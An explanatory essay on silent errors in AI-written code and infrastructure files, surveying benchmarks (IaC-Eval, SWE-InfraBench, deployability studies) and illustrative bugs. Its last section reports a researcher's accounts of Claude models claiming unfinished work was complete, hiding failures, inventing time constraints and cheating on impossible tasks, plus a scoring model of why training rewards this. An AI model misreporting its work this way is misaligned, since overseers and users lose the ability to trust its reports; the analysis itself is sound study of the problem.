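With `break`, a failed request adds one line to the log and ends the loop. With `continue`, the program requests the same page again, because `cursor` changes only after a success. The next attempt works if the failure is brief, which makes the new version look like an improvement. If the failure lasts, the program repeats the request and the log entry as fast as it can. At sketch.dev, changing this one word caused an infinite loop of error logging that crashed the system.

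When a model moves code from one file to another, it often writes the block out again and can change a line in the process. People usually cut and paste, which leaves every word as it was. If the changed line runs only when a request fails, a test in which every request succeeds never reaches it. The change is also hard to see in review, because the usual display shows one block removed from the old file and another added to the new one, and the reviewer has to compare the two word by word to find the difference.

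*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, 2026) offers indirect evidence that agents make more errors when they reorganise code. Ferdous looked for breaking changes, which stop other code that relies on the changed part from working, in 7,191 pull requests from agents and 1,402 from people. Overall, 3.45% of the agents' pull requests contained one, a lower rate than people's. The rate was 6.72% for agents' refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 9.35% for their routine upkeep. Ferdous's tool analyses the structure of the code to find changes such as a removed parameter. It would probably miss a `break` that became `continue`, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model alters a word in passing.

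### A missing shortcut that matters only at scale

Code can return the right answer every time but find it so slowly that the code is unusable. In a benchmark of a language model's Rust rewrite of the SQLite database, looking up rows by primary key (the value that identifies each row) in a 100-row table took 20,171 times as long as in the original.

SQLite keeps the rows of an ordinary table in a tree sorted by an internal row number. A column declared as an integer primary key is another name for that number, so SQLite can go down the tree and rule out about half of the remaining rows with each comparison. The rewrite read the whole table for every lookup. A simplified function (not taken from the rewrite) shows how easily this can happen:

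```
def find(table, column, value):
    if column == "rowid":
        return table.tree.search(value)
    return [row for row in table.rows if row[column] == value]
```

The function has the fast path, but uses it only if the query contains the word `rowid`. Most queries use the name the developer gave the column, such as `id`. They reach the last line, which checks every row and returns the correct one, so a test that compares results passes.

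The missing shortcut explains only part of why the rewrite was 20,171 times slower than SQLite in this benchmark. Finding one row among 100 takes about 7 comparisons in the tree and 100 in a full scan, so 100 lookups take about 700 comparisons in the tree and 10,000 by scanning, a factor of 14. If a comparison takes the same time in both programs, a further factor of about 1,400 must come from elsewhere, such as extra work that the rewrite does for every query. Adding the shortcut would still have left the rewrite far slower than SQLite.

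The balance changes as the table grows:

| Rows in the table | Comparisons per lookup, full scan | Comparisons per lookup, tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 14 | 710 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

At a million rows, the missing shortcut alone causes a slowdown of about 50,000 times. If a developer profiled the program on a small table and removed the other causes of slowness, the database would seem fast but get slower with every row users added.

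### A limit that the code does not mention

Some rules that a program has to obey belong to another company's service and appear nowhere in the project's files. Daniel Doubrovkine, a programmer who maintains an application for the messaging service Slack, asked an AI assistant for a job that would close old group conversations. In simplified form, the assistant wrote:

```
def close_old_conversations():
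    for conversation in old_conversations():
        slack.close(conversation.channel)
        conversation.closed_at = now()
```

The original also skipped conversations that were already closed and logged each one. It did not keep to Slack's limit of one request per second for closing conversations. If Slack answers each request in 0.2 seconds, the loop sends five per second. With three old conversations in a test account, the loop may finish before anyone notices a problem, but with hundreds, Slack starts to refuse requests. According to Doubrovkine, the refusals also affected the application's other calls to Slack, so a low-priority clean-up job stopped the whole application from posting messages or looking up users.

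Doubrovkine told the assistant about the problem. The second version caught Slack's refusal, waited for the time Slack specified, or a minute if it specified none, and tried again. Waiting and retrying is standard advice for rate limits, but here it made matters worse. The application handles many tasks in turn within one process, and Doubrovkine explains that the ordinary `sleep` command held up the other tasks. Even with a pause that let other tasks run, the job would have sent hundreds of requests in a row. The retry also had no limit on attempts.

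To fix the job, Doubrovkine moved it into a task that starts every 30 minutes, put it behind a setting that is off by default, and wrote a separate script to work slowly through the thousands of conversations that had piled up. In the final version, each run closes only a limited number of conversations. At one request per second, a run could close at most 1,800 in 30 minutes, so a backlog of 5,000 needs at least three runs.

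GitHub's Copilot, another AI assistant, wrote the change that limits each run, so a model could write suitable code once a person had identified the shared limit as the problem. Doubrovkine called the first version "plausible-looking, locally coherent, globally wrong". This is one developer's account and gives no rate for such errors, but it shows that a reader can't spot the error by reading the function without knowing Slack's rules and how many conversations are waiting.

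### An error that turns into a value

A program that cannot get the data it needs can stop and report the problem, or it can continue with something else. Continuing is dangerous when the substitute looks like real data:

```
def exchange_rate(currency):
    try:
        return rates_service.get(currency)
    except Exception:
        return 1.0
```

If the rates service is down, this function returns 1.0, which has the right type and is a possible exchange rate. An invoice for 50,000 yen then goes out as one for 50,000 dollars. Without the last two lines, the program would have failed with a message about the rates service. BAML's discarded timeout error, which left users with empty answers, is another example of this pattern.

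A default can also be the right choice. For example, a web page can show a grey outline when a profile picture fails to load without misleading anyone. Harmful and harmless defaults can have the same code structure, so whether one is an error depends on what the value is used for.

*AIRA*, the inspection method from 2026, attributes this habit to models in particular but gives no count. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) provides a partial check. The researchers ran static analysis, which checks code against rules without running it, on functions written by people and by three models. In Java, the rule against catching errors too broadly produced 9,749 warnings for the human code and was among the most frequent sources of warnings. The paper does not list it among the most frequent for any of the models.

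This does not show that models handle errors better, because the models wrote single functions from short descriptions, and a function with no error handling cannot break a rule about catching errors. In one example from the survey by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote a function to swap two items in a list but did not handle positions outside the list. Such a position crashes the program, which makes the mistake easy to notice. A handler that catches every error would prevent the crash but hide the mistake.

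### A safeguard that covers only one process

Web services often run several copies of the same program, called processes, to handle more requests. Each has its own memory. A check that relies on that memory works as long as there is only one process:

```
used_codes = set()

def redeem(code):
    if code in used_codes:
        return "already used"
    used_codes.add(code)
    return apply_discount(code)
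```

If a program keeps its list of used discount codes in memory, a second attempt to use a code fails on a developer's computer, as it should. But when the program runs as four processes, each keeps its own list, so a customer can use the code up to four times. A restart empties the lists, and the code works again. Similarly, a limit of 100 requests per minute allows up to 400 if each of the four processes counts separately. Recording used codes in a shared database prevents their reuse if the database itself rejects a second entry for the same code. If each process instead checks for an entry before writing one, two processes can check at the same moment, find nothing, and both accept the code.

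The available measurements barely touch this pattern. Pylint, the tool that Cotroneo and colleagues used for Python, has only one rule about timing among the 350 they applied. That rule finds a safeguard that fails even within a single process:

```
def withdraw(amount):
    with threading.Lock():
        update_balance(-amount)
```

A lock works only if every call uses the same one. Here each call creates its own, so no call ever waits. Among 285,249 Python functions, the rule produced 16 warnings, all in ChatGPT's code, so this particular error is rare. The tool has no rule for locks or lists that work in one process but not across several, so the count doesn't measure how common those errors are.

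*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* reports that in 22 of its 170 silent failures (12.9%), the agent left out a whole security control that the task required but the existing code did not indicate. These controls were missing entirely, rather than covering too little, but in both kinds of error the surrounding code gives the model nothing to copy, and the function looks complete without the safeguard.

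### Do people and models make different errors?

The comparison by Cotroneo and colleagues is the largest, with 507,044 functions from 16,928 public projects. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, April 2023 version), DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) each wrote their own version of every human-written function from its description. The table gives the share of functions that broke at least one general quality rule and the share with at least one suspected security flaw.

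| Author | Quality rules, Python | Quality rules, Java | Security, Python | Security, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.5% | 34.3% | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 35.3% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% | 8.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% | 5.7% | 6.1% |

The ranking on quality rules differs by language. Qwen2.5-Coder has the highest share in Python and the lowest in Java. On security, every model does worse than people in both languages, although Qwen2.5-Coder is only slightly worse in Python.

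Most of the quality warnings do not indicate a wrong result. Nearly half of those for human Python code (202,259 of 429,247) are about using parts of a program marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose. The most common warning for each model's Python code was an unused argument, with 213,264 cases for Qwen2.5-Coder alone. Some of these are harmless, but others can be silent errors. For example, if a function accepts a `timeout` but never uses it, a caller can set a five-second limit and still wait forever. The study does not show how many of the warnings point to silent errors.

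The comparison also favored people, who had written their functions as part of a working project. The models were given a description that averaged about 25 words, and the two newer models were also given the function's first line. Static rules cannot check whether a function does what its project needs, so the study does not directly measure any of the patterns above except the 16 faulty locks.

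In a study of real pull requests, Kraishan found that agents and people added suspicious security patterns at about the same rate per line. Of the agents' pull requests, 2.9% contained at least one such pattern, a lower share than for people. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Cotroneo and colleagues, because the agents were newer, could read the project, and worked on tasks that people had chosen for them. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mostly give agents repetitive, well-structured work.

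*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) used a detector to identify known bugs that were probably written by models. The detector flagged 10.79% of the bugs from a US database of security flaws and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests open-source programs with unusual inputs.

These percentages are almost impossible to interpret. In one repository that Ji and colleagues studied, the same detector classed 82% of the code as probably model-written in 2021, when AI coding tools had only just appeared, and 70% in 2025. Ji and colleagues warn against treating the early figures as evidence of real use. Even with a perfect detector, the share of bugs that models wrote would not show whether their code is worse than people's, because that also depends on how much of the code they wrote. If models wrote 10% of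 the code and 10% of the bugs, their code would have bugs at the same rate as people's.

### How far the comparisons carry over

To study these errors, researchers first have to identify which code a model wrote, which is difficult. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. They found traces of Claude Code in 850,157 commits (saved changes to a project) up to October 2025. Searching only for the agent's official account would have found 3.3% of them. AIDev, the dataset used in several of the pull-request studies, misses 79% of the projects whose commits show Claude Code use.

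The results from pull requests describe some agents much better than others. Of the 9,428 agent pull requests that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, 6,057 came from OpenAI's Codex and 219 from Claude Code. Some tools leave no trace because they change files under the developer's own name. Researchers can then mistake their output for human work, which would make code from people and models look more alike than it is.

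Current models are much stronger than those in any of these comparisons, so the measured rates do not apply to them. The error patterns may still persist, because some do not depend only on how well a model writes code. For example, even a skilled model cannot tell from a ten-line function that Slack allows one request per second or that the service runs in four processes. A current agent can look up such facts in documentation and deployment files, but it has to recognise that they matter.

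Loud errors are likely to fall fastest, since an agent can find and correct them by compiling and running its code. Silent errors would then make up a larger share of the total, even if they also became rarer. Suppose an older model made 90 loud errors and 10 silent ones, and a newer model made 9 and 5 on the same tasks. The silent share would have risen from 10% to 36%. A developer who judged the newer model by how rarely its code crashed would expect a tenfold improvement, but silent errors, which are the hardest to find, would only have halved. These numbers are invented, because no study has tracked silent errors across generations of models.

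## How often do generated infrastructure files deploy and still do the wrong thing?

Most studies of ordinary code do not separate silent errors from errors that cause a visible failure. Silent errors are easier to count in infrastructure as code because a file can fail at different stages. The tool can reject the file as invalid. The file can be valid, but the cloud provider can fail to build what it describes. Or the provider can build everything, but the result is not what the user asked for.

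Each stage needs its own check. For Terraform, `terraform validate` checks that every field exists and has the right type, and `terraform plan` lists what Terraform would build without building it. Only a real deployment shows whether the cloud accepts the file. To compare the result with the request, someone has to write down what a correct result contains, and several evaluations skip that step.

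### A rule that deletes the invoices

Suppose a company asks a model for a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud, AWS. Invoices go into the folder `invoices/` and must stay there permanently. Temporary exports go into `exports/`, and AWS should delete them after seven days. The model writes this Terraform file (an invented example):

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "billing" {
  bucket = "example-company-billing"
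}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_lifecycle_configuration" "cleanup" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.billing.id

  rule {
    id     = "delete-temporary-exports"
    status = "Enabled"
    filter {}
    expiration {
      days = 7
    }
  }
}
```

Terraform reports no error, and AWS creates the bucket and the deletion rule. But an empty `filter` applies the rule to every file in the bucket, so AWS also deletes each invoice about a week after the company uploads it. The filter should have been `filter { prefix = "exports/" }`.

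The rule's name describes what the user wanted, so a reviewer may not look closely at the filter. An automated check for a bucket with a seven-day deletion rule would pass. A one-hour test deployment would also pass, because no file would be old enough to delete.

### The first benchmarks

In 2024 Kon and colleagues published IaC-Eval, a benchmark of 458 requests for AWS infrastructure, and tested eleven models on it. A Terraform file counted as correct if it passed `terraform plan` and met hand-written rules about what the request required. GPT-4 succeeded on 19.36% of the requests at the first attempt, compared with 86.6% on EvalPlus, a benchmark of ordinary Python functions.

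Part of that gap may come from faults in the benchmark. Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found that only 59% of IaC-Eval's own reference solutions passed `terraform plan`. They also corrected 117 of the 458 sets of rules because those 117 contained errors or accepted only one of several legitimate designs. Such rules mark some correct files as wrong, so GPT-4 may have done better than its score suggests.

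In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) deployed the generated files in a dedicated AWS account, which IaC-Eval and its corrected version don't do. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's own format for infrastructure files. Depending on the model, 20.8% to 30.2% of the files deployed at the first attempt.

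Zhang and colleagues also built a program, IaCGen, that sends error messages back to the model and lets it try again. Within 15 attempts, GPT-4o produced a file that deployed for 55.2% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 for 95.5%. When a cloud engineer also gave advice, all six models produced files that deployed for more than 90% of the tasks within 25 attempts.

Far fewer files contained what the task required. For a random sample of 51 tasks, an expert listed the required resources (the servers, buckets, permissions and other parts that the file creates) and their settings. On average, 58.8% of the final files had all the resources, 40.5% had all the settings, and 25.2% had both. Claude 3.7 did best, with both in 16 of 51 files (31.4%).

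These numbers give a rough estimate of how often a file deploys but is still wrong. Claude 3.7's files for 11 of the 153 tasks still failed to deploy after automated feedback. Even if all 11 were in the sample, 24 of the other 40 files deployed but lacked something on the expert's list. The true share is probably higher, since a random sample would contain only three or four of the 11. However, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such requests are often ambiguous, so some of the missing items may be details the request never mentioned.

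Feedback from a deployment can correct only the faults that stop the deployment. It can also lead a model to replace an error that stops the deployment with one that doesn't. The most common error message, 14.7% of the total, was about a parameter without a value. Sometimes a model had left the value out because the request did not give it, as with the email address for alerts. A model can clear that error by making up an address. AWS accepts any well-formed address, so the file deploys and the alerts reach nobody. Zhang and colleagues did see models invent values, and AWS rejected those that referred to things that did not exist.

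Later in 2025, Davidson and colleagues published Multi-IaC-Eval, which tests three models on Terraform, CloudFormation and the AWS Cloud Development Kit (CDK), a toolkit for describing infrastructure in an ordinary programming language. Grynets, Fursov and colleagues note in *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) that Multi-IaC-Eval's results confirm that syntax is no longer the main obstacle for leading models.

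### Which errors are silent?

In December 2025 Nekrasov and colleagues published the most detailed classification of these errors. They had GPT-4o write one Terraform file for each of IaC-Eval's 458 requests and checked the files with `terraform plan` against an emulator, a program that imitates AWS on a local machine. Of the 458 files, 288 were invalid, and 46 of the 170 valid files (27%) did not match the request.

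| Error | Count | Share | Loud or silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In invalid files** | **774** | | |
| Schema: a field, block or resource that does not exist, or a required one that is missing | 731 | 94.5% | Loud |
| Runtime: for example, a reference to a file that is not there | 31 | 4.0% | Loud |
| Syntax: text that breaks Terraform's grammar | 12 | 1.5% | Loud |
| **In valid files** | **42** | | |
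| A resource that does not fit the request | 14 | 33.3% | Silent |
| A missing resource | 12 | 28.6% | Silent |
| An outdated resource | 10 | 23.8% | Silent |
| The right resource with wrong settings | 6 | 14.3% | Silent |

The 18-to-1 ratio of loud errors to silent ones is a poor measure of the risk to a user. A single invalid file can contain many loud errors (one had 17), and Terraform rejects it before building anything. Nekrasov and colleagues also looked for silent errors only in valid files, so the 288 invalid files may have contained silent errors that weren't counted.

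Most of the errors that Terraform reported came from settings GPT-4o had invented. The model used 326 arguments (named settings) that Terraform did not recognise, and 309 of them appear nowhere in the version history of Terraform's AWS plug-in. The other 17 had once existed, so outdated knowledge explains only about 5% of these errors.

Some of the 46 mismatches are doubtful. One request was for a serverless cluster with three broker nodes for Kafka, a messaging system, and GPT-4o wrote an ordinary cluster. AWS does not let users set the number of brokers in a serverless cluster, so no file could have met the whole request. In another case, GPT-4o left out the setting that makes a hosting environment a web server, but a web server is Terraform's default, so the omission changes nothing. Outdated resources also work until a new version of the plug-in removes them. But rules that check only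 for the expected resources and settings can miss faults such as the empty filter in the invoice example. The 27% could therefore be too high or too low.

### What documentation fixes and what it leaves

Giving a model the documentation should help if it invents settings, and Nekrasov and colleagues tried five ways of doing this. The simplest gives the model the five passages of Terraform's documentation that best match the request. The other four use a graph of AWS resources, their settings and the links between them, and a program extracts the relevant part. The table shows the results for 457 requests.

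| What GPT-4o received | Invalid | Valid but wrong | As requested | Wrong share of valid files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 287 | 46 | 124 | 27% |
| Passages of documentation | 136 | 81 | 240 | 25% |
| Graph | 90 | 100 | 267 | 27% |
| Graph, with optional settings that match the request | 72 | 100 | 285 | 26% |
| The same, with descriptions rewritten by a model | 77 | 94 | 286 | 25% |
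| The same, with linked resources added | 90 | 91 | 276 | 25% |

Documentation more than doubled the number of correct files and, at best, cut the number of invalid files by three quarters. It also roughly doubled the number of silent failures. A team that counted only Terraform's error messages would see a large improvement, even though about one valid file in four was still wrong.

The files that became valid only with documentation may have answered harder requests, which would hide some progress. Nekrasov and colleagues therefore compared only requests that gave a valid file both with and without documentation. The plain passages helped GPT-4o meet these requests more often, while the basic graph made no significant difference. They suggest this is because the passages included examples close to what the user wanted, whereas the graph mostly listed required settings.

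### Was the missing information in the request?

When a request leaves out details that documentation can't supply, a model can ask the user. Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*. They took 300 tasks from IaC-Eval and had a model rewrite each request in vaguer terms. For example, a request to split traffic between two copies of a database became a complaint that the database was slow for users in other regions. Many designs could fix that problem, but the benchmark compares the result with a single reference file.

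In their method, the model writes ten candidate designs, and a program looks for points on which they differ. Suppose five candidates include a NAT gateway, which lets private servers reach the internet, and five do not. A yes-or-no question about the gateway then rules out half of the candidates, whatever the answer. If nine of the ten agree, the question will probably rule out only one. The method measures the value of a question by its entropy, where p is the share of candidates on one side:

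H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A question that splits the candidates evenly gives 1 bit of information, and one that splits them nine to one gives 0.47 bits on average. The method favours questions with the most even splits and rotates between asking about resources, connections and settings. After each answer, it discards the candidates that contradict the answer and generates new ones if fewer than two remain.

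A second model played the user and answered from the reference file. Yang and colleagues then scored how close the final design came to that file. The structure score compares the resources and the connections between them, and 100% is an exact match. The other score, F1, compares exact resources and settings. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of generated items that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference items that the model generated).

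| Model | Questions | How it chose them | Structure | Exact resources and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | Model's own choice | 53.2% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | Differences between candidates | 64.7% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | Differences between candidates | 49.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | Differences between candidates | 54.8% | 26.5% |

Asking better questions and asking more questions both helped. The answers came only from the reference file, so part of what the model lacked must have been information the user had, rather than knowledge of AWS. But the designs remained far from the reference even after 15 questions. One reason is that a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Five answers can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 designs, and a file with a few dozen settings allows far more. The scoring is also strict. If the reference gives a network the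 address range 10.0.0.0/16 and the model chooses 10.1.0.0/16, the setting counts as wrong, although either range would often work.

None of these differences showed up in Terraform's own checks. About 90% of the files passed on the first attempt and 97% to 99% passed after one repair, regardless of how the model's questions were chosen.

### Changing code that already exists

Engineers change existing infrastructure more often than they write it from scratch. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that tested 20 models on 100 changes to Python projects that use AWS CDK. CDK converts the Python code into a CloudFormation file, and unit tests inspect that file without deploying it.

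The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 34% of the tasks on the first attempt, although it passed 53.1% of the individual tests. Syntax errors, such as a wrong property name, made up 40% to 85% of the failures, depending on the model. As in the taxonomy, silent errors were less common: 5% to 30% of the failures were logical errors, where the code was well formed but did not do what the task required.

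Given a second attempt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64% with the complete test output and 44% with only basic error messages and the number of failed tests. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the complete output often contains the expected value, which a model can copy without understanding the fault. A real user has no such tests unless someone has already worked out what the file should contain. Adding AWS documentation to the complete test output raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 from 56% to 65%, the highest score in the study, but lowered GPT-4.1 from 48% to 26%.

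### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In a study published in July 2026, Grynets and colleagues took three applications and removed the files that tell Docker how to build and run them. They then had GPT Codex 5.3 recreate those files from the source code, with no description of the infrastructure. They judged each result by sending requests through the whole application. In a voting application, for example, they cast a vote and checked that it appeared in the results.

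Two of the three applications worked immediately, and the third worked after Grynets and colleagues changed the version of Rust. The model had identified every service, port and database connection, but not the developers' security boundaries. All three generated versions put every service on one shared network, although the developers had separated them. In both applications with an internal backend, the generated file opened the backend's port to the host machine. Both applications also served their web pages from a development server instead of a production server.

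The source code shows that the web page calls the backend, but not that everything else should be blocked from calling it. Grynets and colleagues propose a short written specification for such decisions but did not test whether it would correct the files. Three applications are too few to estimate a rate, and all three are public Docker samples, so the model may have seen the original files in training.

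In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (August 2026), Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz measured what happens when the request does state the security requirements. They ran seven models on 17 IaC-Eval tasks about storage, encryption keys and networks, generating 510 files per model. They then used two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, to search the valid files for insecure settings, but did not deploy the files or compare them with the rest of the request.

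GPT-5.4 wrote the most files that passed `terraform validate` (85.3%), but only 62.4% of its files also passed `terraform plan`. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 80.4% and 71.2%. Across all models, 346 of the 413 failures at the planning stage came from a variable without a value. Leaving a variable unset can be sensible, since it lets the user supply something the model could not know.

When the request did not mention security, 4 of 134 files from Claude Opus 4 passed the security scanner Trivy and none passed Checkov, another scanner. When the request listed the scanners' checks and the settings they require, 124 passed Trivy (92.5%) and 31 passed Checkov (23.1%). Claude could therefore write most of the settings that Trivy looks for, but rarely did so unasked. For GPT-5.4, 2 of about 140 files passed Trivy when the request did not mention security. With general security advice, 51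 passed, but with the detailed list only 24 did, partly because the model attempted more complicated designs.

A failed scan does not always mean that a file is wrong. One of the most frequent Checkov failures, with 534 cases, was a bucket with no copy in a second region, which many buckets do not need. Zhang and colleagues found that on average only 8.4% of the deployable files to which Checkov's rules applied passed them all, but some of the files that failed may likewise not be wrong.

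### Newer models and timing faults

Newer models have replaced every model in these evaluations. The pass rates that include a check against the request come from models of spring 2025 or earlier, even in SWE-InfraBench, which appeared in June 2026. The evaluations of later models were more limited. Vargas and colleagues did not test whether GPT-5.4's files met the whole request, Grynets and colleagues tried GPT Codex 5.3 on only three applications, and Claude Opus 4.6 received similarity scores instead of a pass rate. It is therefore unknown how often current models produce files that deploy but do the wrong thing.

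None of these evaluations appears to test whether timing values are compatible, or what happens when part of a running system fails. `terraform plan` doesn't start any systems, so no timeout can expire. Zhang and colleagues started the systems but deleted them after each test. Grynets and colleagues state that their requests did not cover restarts, heavy load or recovery.

One evaluation checks a few constraints between settings. Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, trained a small model to write Kubernetes files, and 183 of 200 passed all their checks. One check compares the label that a network service looks for with the labels on the programs it should reach. If they don't match, the file is still valid, but the service has nothing to send requests to. None of the checks compares durations, so a heartbeat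 interval of 60 seconds with a timeout of 30 seconds would pass.

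## Why do models write code that looks finished and is wrong?

A model might write a 60-second heartbeat interval next to a 30-second timeout for any of four reasons. It may choose each number only to suit the line it is on. It may never have seen what the rest of the system needs. Its training may have rewarded files that pass a check, whether or not they work. Or it may know that the timeout has to be longer but not use that knowledge unless asked. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same file, and they need different remedies.

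### Numbers that suit their own line

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far, and the software picks one of the likely ones. The probability of a whole file is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, so it can in principle take account of an interval set forty lines earlier. According to the local-prediction explanation, nearby text and common patterns usually outweigh that interval. After `timeout_seconds:`, 30 is a likely next value almost regardless of the rest of the file.

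Suppose 60% of the files that a model learned from combine a 10-second heartbeat interval with a 40-second timeout, and the other 40% combine 30 seconds with 120. Both combinations tolerate two lost heartbeats if delivery times vary little. A model that picked each value independently, as often as it appears in those files, would combine a 30-second interval with a 40-second timeout in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of its own files. A system with those settings would raise a false alarm after a single lost heartbeat, although both values come from correct files.

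Some of the errors already described fit this explanation. At sketch.dev, `continue` was as grammatical as the `break` it replaced. Most of the Terraform settings that GPT-4o invented had never existed, as one would expect from a model that extends a naming pattern.

We can test whether a model considers the interval when it chooses a timeout by giving it a file with a 10-second interval, asking for the timeout, then changing the interval to 30 seconds and asking again. If the timeout grows in proportion, the model is taking the interval into account. If errors are as common when the two settings are next to each other as when they are in different files, the distance between the settings isn't causing the errors.

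Mehta found that repeated runs fail in the same way, so the failures can't be explained by the software happening to pick an unlikely token. They could still come from the model giving a wrong token a high probability. A token with a probability of 99% is picked in every one of five runs about 95% of the time.

### Facts that nobody gave the model

Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information for any author to get the value right. For example, two sites might each send a heartbeat every 5 seconds, with delivery times that vary by up to 2 seconds. The first loses at most two heartbeats in a row and must react within 20 seconds, so its timeout has to be more than 17 seconds and no more than 20. The second sometimes loses five in a row and can wait a minute, so its timeout has to be more than 32 seconds and no more than 60. No single timeout suits both, so if both teams send the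 model the same request and get the same number, at least one of them gets a faulty file, however good the model is.

Models can write code that looks finished and is wrong when they lack information they need. For example, when Grynets and colleagues generated Docker files with a model, the source code didn't specify which services to keep apart.

A model can ask for information it is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user does not reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits when the decision is important. This is the company's own description, and users of the next version have complained of the opposite. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems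 yet struggles to work out what the user wanted.

A model also has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. A missing email address for alerts at least produces an error message. But nothing in the request indicates that there is a 30-second limit in another team's repository, so a model that assumes a sensible value has no reason to think the choice matters.

The agent that settled for a "likely acceptable" design had read the requirement it broke, so missing information cannot have been the cause. Reinforcement learning may explain this kind of behaviour.

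### Rewards for looking finished

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. The grader may be a test suite, another model or a person, and it can reward only what it can detect.

Let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds and q the chance that the grader notices a false claim of success. A success earns 1 point, and an admitted or detected failure earns 0. With invented values of p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the average scores are:

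| What the model does | Average score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and admits failure | p | 0.60 |
| Skips the hard part and claims success | 1 − q | 0.70 |
| Tries, and claims success either way | p + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 0.88 |

Training would strengthen the habit in the last row even if the model never reasons about the grader. Admitting a failure would score higher on average than hiding it only if the grader gave an admitted failure more than 0.7 points or caught false claims more often.

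Ryan Greenblatt makes this argument most fully in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), which draws mainly on Greenblatt's own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. They usually skipped the harder parts, where nobody could tell right away whether the work was complete.

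Greenblatt once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program work on other tasks while one waits, and to make it interruptible at several points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still called the old ones. It added no interruption points and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it removed only some of them, again without mentioning the rest.

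Another time, a model ran a script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model turned out to know about the failure.

Greenblatt also tried to force the model to finish the task. One safeguard let the model stop only after it had written a sentence stating that it had completed the task and gone through a checklist. The model sometimes wrote this sentence when it was false, and it also cited time constraints that did not exist.

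Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking and blames it mainly on poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt suspects it comes from a jumble of learned habits, helped along by something like motivated reasoning. The explanation doesn't depend on deliberate sabotage or a coherent hidden goal, and Greenblatt reports never having seen an Anthropic model tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

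Some of the evidence points specifically to training. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. A model would learn to do that if its training had penalised runs that exceeded the limit. Greenblatt also cites Anthropic's figures for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was clearly instructed not to cheat but did so on about 20% of impossible tasks, so unclear requests cannot explain the cheating.

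The rest is one expert's experience, without counts. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is biased, because the tasks were unusually hard, often ran for a long time without supervision and often weren't ordinary programming. Greenblatt expects far fewer of these problems when a developer works closely with a model on typical code. In many of the examples, Greenblatt could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the right habits.

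### What the replies add

The post drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the same title, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One reply summarizes the post's argument. Training can favor one strategy over another only as far as the grader can tell their results apart. When a task is hard to check, work that only looks successful gets the same reward as work that is successful. Looking successful is easier, so training drifts towards it.

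An employee of an AI company objected to the tone of the post more than to its claims. The employee argued that current models do not scheme against their developers or strategically hide their mistakes, and that they generally admit a mistake when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models admit mistakes when asked and mostly agreed that they don't strategically hide them, but was less sure that no model works out what its training rewards and acts on that. Another commenter thought Greenblatt had understated the case, because all the examples would also fit a model that does its best to produce whatever training would reward.

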